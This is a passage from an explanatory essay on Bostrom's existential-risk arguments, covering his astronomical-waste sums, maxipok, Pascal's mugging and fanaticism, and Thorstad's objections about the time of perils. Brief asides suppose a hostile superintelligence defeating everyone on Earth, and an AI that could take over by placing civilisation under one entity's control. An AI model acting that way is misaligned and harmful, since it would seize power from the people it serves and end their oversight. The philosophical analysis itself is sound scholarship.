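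The paper ends with maxipok, a rule of thumb that tells people to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster.

### The transhumanist setting

In 1998 Bostrom and fellow philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, Bostrom (1998) gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline", and promised to make the public more aware of the benefits "but also the risks" of the technologies involved. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he wrote that the founders also wanted to get away from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in the movement's earlier gatherings.

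The association published a journal, which Bostrom edited for a time. It was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Its early issues covered brain-scale computer hardware, attitudes to cryonic preservation and life among "Jupiter brains". The journal's *Journal History* describes it as peer-reviewed and open to subjects that many mainstream journals avoid as too speculative. *Journal History* dates the change of name to 2004, but Walker (2001), then the editor, announced it in the journal in July 2001, eight months before Bostrom's paper appeared.

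The audience for the original talk, in Palo Alto in April 2001, had similar interests. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) gives the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". According to the Foresight Institute's programme for the gathering, its chairman, Eric Drexler, spoke twice about nanotechnology, and the Singularity Institute, which worked on artificial intelligence, held an evening session. "Run-away AI" had been a topic there a year earlier, according to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering*. The audience's interests make it less surprising that nanotechnology takes up two of the eleven places in Bostrom's ranking.

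Bostrom posted a draft to a transhumanist mailing list in May 2001 and planned to give the talk again at a conference in Berlin. Early praise came from the same circles. Writing from the Singularity Institute, Atkins (2002), in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, called the paper "one of the more definitive works in this area". The paper also had readers outside the movement. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Leslie for comments and mentions discussions with Peter Singer.

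### Does the definition presuppose transhumanism?

Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's perspective to two moral views, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. *Endgame Philosophy* objects more strongly and finds it astonishing that anyone could regard "merely remaining human" as a kind of existential threat.

If ten billion people lived in peace and good health, with roughly today's technology, until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years, that would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition of a crunch, because humanity would never become posthuman. Many of us would call the same outcome a triumph. Bostrom says that a failure to develop technological civilisation would count as an existential disaster, and that without technology our chances of avoiding one would be nil. As an argument for technology this is circular, because it follows from his definitions.

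The definition mentions only "potential", without saying what humanity has the potential for, so it can be read as leaving people to supply their own view of what makes a future good. Other passages in Bostrom support this neutral reading. He explains a terminal harm in terms of the life its victims aspire to, and he leaves open what is desirable when he discusses shrieks. He also says that if it really were better not to exist, voluntary extinction would not be an existential disaster. In the abstract of his 2013 paper, on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk* site, he appeals to "many theories of value".

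A good test of the reply is whether an opponent of transhumanism could use the definition. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that mastery over human nature would dehumanise us, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama thought that enhancement might destroy whatever gives all people equal dignity and rights. Someone with these fears could accept Bostrom's definition word for word and conclude that a permanent posthuman world would be an existential catastrophe, while the billion peaceful years would be a success. They would have no reason to want posthumanity, though they might still want some advanced technology, such as rockets to deflect a large asteroid.

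The objection therefore holds against the four classes but not against the definition. A failure to become posthuman counts as a crunch, whatever anyone thinks of posthumanity, whereas the definition doesn't assume that such a failure is a loss. But with a neutral definition, people can agree on what "existential risk" means and still disagree about which futures to prevent. Most people would want to prevent extinction and a collapse without recovery, but not technological arrest. Someone who rejects transhumanism can therefore use Bostrom's term but not his 25% figure, which includes the chance of futures they might be happy with.

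## Why did small reductions in existential risk seem so valuable?

Bostrom's 2002 paper described the harm of an existential disaster as enormous without putting a number on it. A year later, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, calculated one. The article begins with stars that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives, so each year of delay in settling other star systems means that people who could have lived never will.

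### Counting the lives lost to delay

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom takes it to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars, and supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ (ten billion) people:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people

If each of them lives for about a century, then every century of delay costs 10²³ lives. There are about 3.2 billion seconds in a century, so the loss per second is:

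10²³ lives ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives

That is about 30 trillion lives a second, which Bostrom gives cautiously as "over ten trillion".

This is his lowest estimate, because it assumes everyone has a biological body. The number is far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom uses an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and assumes a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. He converts this into about 10²⁹ lives lost per second, though dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸. The computer figure came from an unpublished manuscript, so it is much more speculative than the number of stars.

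Bostrom says the argument requires only that the numbers be huge, whatever their exact values. It also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because people commonly think that even today's lives usually are. Finally, it assumes that a person's welfare matters just as much if many others are happy or if that person lives later. People who aren't utilitarians can accept this. They might value friendship, noble character or art as well as pleasure, as long as some significant part of what they value adds up across people in this way.

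### From speed to safety

So far, this reasoning seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives, even on the lowest estimate. Hardly any other cause could do as much good.

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong lesson. A delay loses a thin slice of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a settled supercluster would support a constant population for a billion years. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is then worth:

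0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom argues that someone maximising the expected number of good lives should accept a delay of "over 10 million years" in colonising space in return for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, because galaxies last for billions of years. The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent are years or decades, so he concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

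He also overstates the case by claiming that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. On the same assumptions, settling space one year sooner is worth as much as a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, so a smaller reduction would be worth less than the year.

Bostrom uses "safety" to mean the probability that humanity will eventually colonise the universe. By this measure, a billion peaceful years confined to Earth would be almost as great a loss as extinction, because ten billion people are only one ten-trillionth of the 10²³ who could live in the supercluster. His 2002 definition would class that outcome as a "crunch". The 2003 argument is therefore a poor one to offer anyone who doesn't already care about settling space.

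### What if only present people count?

So far the argument relies on the total view. Bostrom then considers a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. Almost anything that changes the distant future also changes who is conceived, as Clare's decision to wait did in Parfit's example, so in practice this view leaves very few future people whom an action could make better or worse off.

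On this view, sudden extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people already alive. Bostrom assumes that about six billion people would each lose an average of 40 years of life, or 240 billion years altogether. He puts this in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outweigh every other cause, and what each person should do would depend on where they were best placed to help.

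Bostrom also argues that some people now alive might benefit from the settlement of space if researchers learned to stop ageing soon enough. Forecasts of technology are so unreliable that he thinks it would be overconfident to give this a probability below about 1%. A 1% chance of living for a billion years equals ten million expected years of life, which is 250,000 times the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take from someone. The comparison assumes that the billionth year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom recognises that more of a good thing often adds little. Bill Gates, he notes, does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But he thinks longer lives and greater mental powers might be different.

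If people alive today could benefit from technology that prevents death from old age, they have an enormous stake in avoiding extinction, but also in speed, because anyone who dies before the technology arrives gets none of the benefit. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict. Someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the near certainty that delay will let people die who might have been saved. Bostrom's conclusion that safety always comes first therefore depends on counting people who don't yet exist.

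### The sums of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave a version that needs neither space travel nor digital minds. He assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. With lives of about 100 years, this gives:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

He then considered a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of one is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is:

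10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for every $3,710 it receives. At that price, saving the 100 million lives in Bostrom's calculation would cost $371 billion, so anyone who accepts the calculation should prefer the tiny reduction in existential risk to malaria nets as long as it costs less than that. Nearly all the value comes from people who don't exist yet. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction is worth at most 80 lives, or about $300,000.

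A second calculation in the 2013 paper allows for minds running on computers throughout the accessible universe, which Bostrom thought could mean at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then supposed a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The gain should be:

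10⁵⁰ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom says the reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but his own premises give a result ten billion times larger. The error understates his case, and correcting it would not change his conclusion, because both figures are vastly greater than the number of people alive.

Both calculations treat the reduction in risk as an increase in the probability of getting the whole future, not just of surviving the next century. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this distinction matters a great deal if later centuries are dangerous too.

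### Maxipok

Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb called maxipok. He first stated it in 2002 as "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. His 2013 version differs only in minor wording.

Bostrom's argument for the rule changed more than its wording. In 2002 he relied on both the enormous harm and the "very substantial" combined probability of existential risks. By 2013 he argued that the future could be so large that even a minute reduction in the probability would be enough to justify the rule. In both papers he limited the rule to people acting for the good of humanity as a whole, so it didn't cover personal decisions such as how much a parent should spend on a child.

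Bostrom calls maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", which means a rule for seeking an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. Under maxipok, every future without an existential catastrophe counts as good enough, and people should make such a future as likely as possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges this way of choosing priorities, since some of those futures could be much better than others.

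Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom shows that maximin would discourage efforts to prevent disasters, because some existential risks are beyond anyone's control. For example, a change in the structure of empty space might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do. If a government can spend its money on either detecting asteroids or a huge party, maximin recommends the party, because that is the better choice if everyone is about to die anyway. Maxipok recommends detecting asteroids, because it makes survival slightly more likely.

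Maxipok is only a rule of thumb because, as Bostrom says, preventing global disaster is not the only moral aim. He thought it useful mainly for setting priorities. People like to give to projects that make them feel good, but an existential catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no victims who could thank them. He therefore suggested giving more social credit to people who spend time and money on global safety.

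### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a chance of eternal salvation was reason enough to live a religious life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, described a similar problem with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, even a minute probability that he is telling the truth makes the expected deaths outweigh the five dollars. Yudkowsky worried more about machines than people, because most people would dismiss the mugger, whereas an AI that calculated every probability might base its actions on tiny differences between absurd possibilities.

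Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's Mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. His Pascal always maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. The mugger promises to pay him back generously if he hands over his wallet. Pascal replies that larger promises are less believable, and that he doubts the mugger even has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Suppose that Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the offer is genuine at one in ten quadrillion. The offer is then worth:

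10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

By his own principles, Pascal should hand over the wallet, and he does. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he is wrong about his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid being robbed again.

The arithmetic is the same as Bostrom's in 2013. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one in ten quadrillion is worth as much as saving one person for certain. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger robs one of Pascal's descendants by citing research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, instead of claiming magical powers as the earlier mugger did.

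Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that, for any good outcome you could have for certain and any probability above zero, there is some finite outcome so good that you should prefer that probability of getting it. He illustrates the problem with a choice between two charities. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria with your $2,000. The other does research that will almost certainly fail, but might allow blissful minds to exist indefinitely in the distant future. Even if the research has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, expected value theory favours it, and would still do so if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria.

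### How small are the probabilities?

The first reply is that existential risk is unlike a mugger's promise because its probability is not tiny. Bostrom put the total risk at 25% or more, and Leslie put the risk of extinction at 5% even without the doomsday argument. If either estimate is roughly right, justifying precautions doesn't require an exotic theory of probability. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post about Pascal's mugging, objects to using that name for every argument that involves a low probability and huge stakes.

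But a risk can be large even if one person can do little to change it. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers a young person deciding whether to become a diplomat to help prevent nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war this century may be substantial, but the chance that her career will decide whether one happens is very small. She could probably do more certain good in another job.

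Her position is not obviously fanatical, because other people are working on the same problem. Suppose a million people, contributing equally, can together reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Each person's share is one millionth of a percentage point, the same reduction as in Bostrom's first calculation. If it makes sense for the million to act, it is hard to say that each of them is being mugged.

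The reply that existential risk is large works for the sum with 10¹⁶ lives but is much weaker for the one with 10⁵². The work of reducing the risk by one percentage point would have to be divided among 10¹⁸ people, millions of times as many as have ever lived, for each person's share to be as small as 10⁻²⁰. By the reasoning of the 2003 article, a reduction that small is worth a delay of less than a thousandth of a second if the future lasts a billion years.

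### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

The simplest way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Wilkinson traces this proposal to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century, and some philosophers still defend it. But suppose a million people could together remove a percentage point of risk, with each contributing one in a hundred million. If the threshold is one in a million, each person ignores their own contribution, and the whole percentage point of risk remains. The threshold could instead apply to the group's combined effect, but then someone has to decide which actions belong to the same group.

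*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that the difficulty is more general. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers you 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade looks worth taking because it multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the probability of getting it. But after 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die without getting any extra time.

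You can respond in only three ways. You can accept the whole sequence, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. You can refuse at some point, which they call timid, because it means that no reward, however large, would persuade you to accept a slightly smaller chance of getting it. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means denying that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement. They find all three unattractive. Someone who holds the total view and maximises expected value has to be reckless, because there is no limit to how much value more happy lives can add.

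The most natural way to be timid is to set such a limit, so that extra lives add less and less as the total approaches it. But then the right choice can depend on people who died long ago. For example, suppose that the value of a world in which *n* billion happy people ever live is *n* ÷ (*n* + 10), which gets closer and closer to 1 as *n* grows. You can add one billion happy lives for certain, or take a 5% chance of adding 1,000 billion. The expected gains are:

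| Happy people who have already lived | One billion more for certain | 5% chance of 1,000 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 60 billion | 0.0020 | 0.0067 |

You should choose the certain billion if nobody in the past had a happy life, but gamble if 60 billion people did. So before deciding, you would need to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt, even though you can't affect them. Wilkinson regards this as one of the most serious objections to rejecting fanaticism. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of the argument against more recent criticism.

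He also doubts that our horror at fanaticism is good evidence against it, since people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a better reason to take a 1% risk of extinction seriously than to accept a gamble with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, because they show that people neglect differences between probabilities, not that it is wrong to refuse a bet one is practically certain to lose.

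Accepting fanaticism also creates a problem for anyone who relies on it to defend existential risk reduction. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories are "infinity-obsessed", meaning that they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward. Even 10⁵² lives is finite, so a project with the remotest chance of producing infinitely many lives would take priority over reducing existential risk, unless reducing that risk were itself the best way to produce them. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that our actions might affect an infinite number of people, but sets the possibility aside.

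Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for objects of moderate size and speed but fails at the extremes. An expected value calculation might likewise be a good guide to a 1% risk but not to a risk of 10⁻²⁰, though we can't tell from the comparison where it stops working.

Tarsney defends a position between the two sides, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, a donor could rationally either give up a guaranteed good for a minute reduction in existential risk or decline to. But he argues that even theories that reject fanaticism will often lead to the same choices as maximizing expected value, because people are already very uncertain about how much good and bad there is in the parts of the world they can't affect.

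## What must be true for that calculation to hold?

In Bostrom's 2013 calculation, a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth 100 million lives. This holds only if humanity can expect a very long future once it survives the present dangers, and if it is a loss when people who could have lived never do. Thorstad has challenged the first assumption using the longtermists' own arithmetic. The objection to the second is much older and is about whether anyone loses by never existing.

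### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument. In a simple model that he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same probability, *r*, of an existential catastrophe. Any such catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value follows it. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the whole future is:

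*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20% a century, and 999*v* if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, but can do nothing about later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* now and a future worth 4*v*, which makes 5*v* altogether. The cut makes that outcome two percentage points more likely:

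0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains *f* times *v*, the value of one more century, whatever the level of risk. When risk is higher, the same fractional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Removing this century's risk altogether gains only *v*.

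On this model, Bostrom's figure shrinks drastically. He assumed a billion people at a time, living for about 100 years each, so *v* is a billion lives. If the risk is 20% in every century, his reduction of one millionth of a percentage point is worth:

10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ lives = 50 lives

To get anything like 100 million, the risk in later centuries would have to be about one in ten million or lower.

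Thorstad tries several ways of rescuing the larger figure. Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people live in them, or live better. The same 10% cut in this century's risk would then gain:

| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk every century | 0.2% risk every century |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| In proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
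| With the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| With the cube of time | 60.5*v* | about 75 million *v* |

The value might grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. Growth helps, but far more when the risk is low. Lasting reductions in risk make less difference than one might expect. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would add only about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by 90% in every century would add only 45*v*.

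A tenth of a century of life for everyone on Earth is a large benefit, and Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes that it is astronomically valuable. If a project lowers this century's risk by one trillionth, it gains a trillionth of a century of human life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also objects that the published calculations use cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period, ignore background risk, and neglect changes in population. Bostrom's calculation illustrates the first two problems. If each century carries a 20% risk, the chance of surviving the ten million centuries in his calculation is practically zero, and would remain so even if people removed all of this century's risk. Background risk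 matters because a war could end humanity's future even if people prevent a pandemic. Calculations like Bostrom's also hold population constant for a billion years, whereas the demographic models Thorstad prefers project a decline.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions whether extinction risk is so high. The economist Nicholas Stern had used an annual risk of 0.1%, which comes to about 10% a century. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, suggested this was at least ten times too high. The reply also cites Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. But anyone who relies on a low risk has to give up the alarming estimates that often accompany appeals to donors, unless the risk is high now and will fall later.

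### If the danger is temporary

Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". He imagined civilisations on many worlds acquiring the means to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what people may do and pass through safely, and the others perish. Thorstad uses the phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for some time and then, if humanity survives, drop to a low level.

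Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. The chance of reaching safety is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises it to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6%. A safe future is worth 9,999*v* by the formula above, so the gain is:

0.016 × 9,999*v* ≈ 160*v*

That is 1,600 times as much as when the risk never falls. But it depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk eventually becomes, as Thorstad's results for the same 10% cut show:

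| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

(At one point in his text Thorstad gives the 160*v* result for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16*v*.)

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should spend a lot on surviving it. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die before then, so would do better to enjoy the time left.

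So a high risk weakens the longtermist case unless it will soon pass. If only two centuries are dangerous, a higher risk strengthens the case, because a 10% cut is worth 160*v* when the risk is 20% and about 90*v* when it is 10%.

A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Someone might give only a 1% probability to a future in which two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of one in a million per century. In that future, reaching safety would be worth about a million *v*, and the 10% cut in this century's risk would gain 16,000*v*. Multiplying that gain by the 1% probability still leaves 160*v*. Thorstad's doubts about the hypothesis would have to be very strong to bring the value back down to 0.1*v*. But the smaller the probability, the more the case relies on the reasoning that led Bostrom's Pascal to hand over his wallet.

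### Will people become wiser?

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, and that this "situation is unsustainable". He thinks that over the next few centuries, humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or probably lose its long-term potential permanently. He hopes it will become a society that never poses such risks to itself again.

Ord's point that the present level of risk can't last is persuasive, because nobody survives a 20% risk indefinitely. But from this we can infer only that risk must fall if humanity is to have a long future, not how likely that future is. To address that likelihood, Ord appeals to what he calls civilisational virtues, such as patience, prudence and unity, which humanity might develop even if individuals changed very little.

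Thorstad objects that the idea lacks detail, and tests it on two of the virtues, equal concern for everyone and patience. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone equally, it would be protecting twenty times as many people. He thinks this is far too little, since the risk might have to fall by a factor of thousands. Voters might also reject any government that was much more patient than they were.

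His argument about unity is weaker than it looks because it measures only how much more a united humanity would care about the risk, not how much more it could do. In Bostrom's example of a dangerous replicator, a ban that every country obeys might remove a danger that a ban with a few exceptions would leave in place.

Some people expect the danger to end when humanity settles other planets, because a single disaster could then no longer kill everyone. That reasoning holds for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at one in 10,000, a tiny part of his total. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that could defeat everyone on Earth, and terrorists able to spread a lethal virus around the world could probably send it to Mars as well. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but Thorstad thinks they are millennia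 away, far too late for the time of perils to be short.

Thorstad leaves out the important argument that advanced artificial intelligence might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He says the question is too large for his paper. The omission matters because this is one of the few proposed mechanisms that could make the risk fall both quickly and very far.

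### Will richer people buy more safety?

Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about further consumption. They call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk might follow a similar path. In his view, humanity now has technology powerful enough to destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

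In his model, workers produce either consumption goods, *C*, or safety goods, *H*. Existential risk rises with consumption and falls with safety:

risk = *k* × *C*ᵃ ÷ *H*ᵇ

Here *k*, *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. If both kinds of output double, the risk doubles, because consumption multiplies it by four and safety only halves it. To keep the risk steady when consumption doubles, people have to produce four times as much safety, so more of them must work on it. Aschenbrenner thinks they would choose to, because as people get richer, each extra purchase means less to them and they lose more by dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". But Aschenbrenner warns that if risk rises steeply enough with the size of the economy, and research yields less and less, catastrophe may be impossible to avoid.

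Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but has three doubts about it:

- In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction mostly blame technologies such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology.
- Extra work on safety may not help much, and can create dangers of its own. Protecting the Earth from large asteroids requires a way to deflect them, and Ord fears that people would be more likely to use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.
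- The result assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In reality each country would prefer the others to pay, and politicians think about the next election.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later version of the model, deals with the first doubt. In it, technology raises the risk directly, and at first there is no safety policy. Suppose a stage of technology carries a 1% annual risk and lasts 50 years. The chance of surviving it is about 61%. If people develop technology twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 78%. If development stops at that stage, the risk continues every year until catastrophe is certain.

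The authors conclude that faster progress lowers the total risk as long as the risk will eventually fall towards zero. If it won't, survival is impossible at any speed. But this version gives no reason to expect the fall, and they admit that someone who relied on it would be acting on "blind hope".

They therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. *A* is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share of it that the planner allows. The annual risk is a constant multiplied by *A*ᵅ and *x*ᵝ. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the risk when *x* stays the same. But suppose the planner halves *x*, so that people consume exactly as much as before. The risk then changes by a factor of:

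2 × (½)² = ½

A society that forgoes the extra consumption can therefore be safer than it was before the new technology arrived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that "safety is a luxury". If the value of additional consumption falls quickly enough, a planner will give up enough of it for safety that humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

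They say in a footnote that they believe this model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It meets his point about consumption, but the example works because β is larger than α, which means that spending on safety can always remove more risk than new technology adds. Thorstad's asteroid case calls that assumption into question. The planner also still makes the best choice, though the authors allow that severe policy failures could reverse their conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling.

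Speed also matters less if the danger lies in developing a technology for the first time. If each new invention is like a turn at Russian roulette, taking the turns sooner doesn't change the chance of surviving them all. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more qualified conclusion. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth can also increase safety.

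The growth models give a reason to expect risk to fall, which Sagan never gave. But according to Thorstad's table, the calculation holds only if risk falls within a few centuries, and to a very low level. Thorstad says Aschenbrenner's original model allows risk to keep rising for several centuries before it falls.

### Is it a loss if future people never exist?

The calculation assumes that later centuries of human life are valuable even though nobody alive today will see them. On a strict person-affecting view, preventing them is no loss in itself, because people who never exist cannot be harmed.

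Many people who doubt that view still accept an asymmetry, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan discussed in 1981. They think the fact that a child would have a miserable life is a reason not to have the child, but the fact that a child would have a happy life isn't in itself a reason to have one. One natural explanation is that someone born into misery has a complaint against whoever created them, while a child who would have been happy but is never born doesn't exist to complain.

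The standard reply is Parfit's non-identity problem. If Clare conceives now, her child would have no complaint, so this explanation gives her no reason to wait. Most people think she does have a reason to wait, so the explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

The asymmetry can still hold despite this. You have a reason to keep any promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, perhaps you should have the happier child if you have one at all, but you don't need to have any.

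Extinction raises a more awkward problem for the asymmetry. Suppose that one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would be miserable. Under the asymmetry, those ten trillion lives would count against the future, and the happy lives would add nothing in its favour. A painless end to humanity would then be an improvement, which few defenders want to say. They can reply that happy lives offset miserable ones but add nothing beyond that. They then need to explain why happiness can offset misery but has no value when there is no misery to offset.

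Treating extra people as neutral also faces the philosopher John Broome's "greediness objection", which Frick (2017) discusses in *On the survival of humanity*. Suppose a policy makes everyone now alive slightly worse off and also adds some happy people. If adding them makes the world neither better nor worse, we might expect the policy as a whole to be bad. But "neither better nor worse" can't mean "exactly as good", because two possible extra people could differ in how happy they would be. It has to cover a range, so a policy that slightly harms existing people can still fall within that range and count as neither better nor worse overall. The neutrality is greedy because it swallows up harms that ought to count.

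The total view avoids these difficulties, at the price of the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Reasons that do not depend on numbers

You can think extinction would be terrible without settling any of this, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be among the worst events imaginable on almost any view. But Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The main difference is that others will outlive them, which leaves the question of why that should matter.

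Some philosophers think human extinction matters only through its effects on existing people. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. People who are never born can't object to anything. She therefore argues that extinction would be wrong only because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it would cause existing people, not because it would prevent future lives or end rational life and civilisation. On this view, a painless extinction that everyone freely chose might not be wrong.

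Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it, which is a different aim from having as many happy people as possible. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive, but needn't want the largest possible number of tigers. On this view, the loss of humanity is a reason to prevent extinction, but a future with ten trillion people isn't a thousand times as important to protect as one with ten billion, so Bostrom can't multiply the value of preventing extinction by the number of future people.

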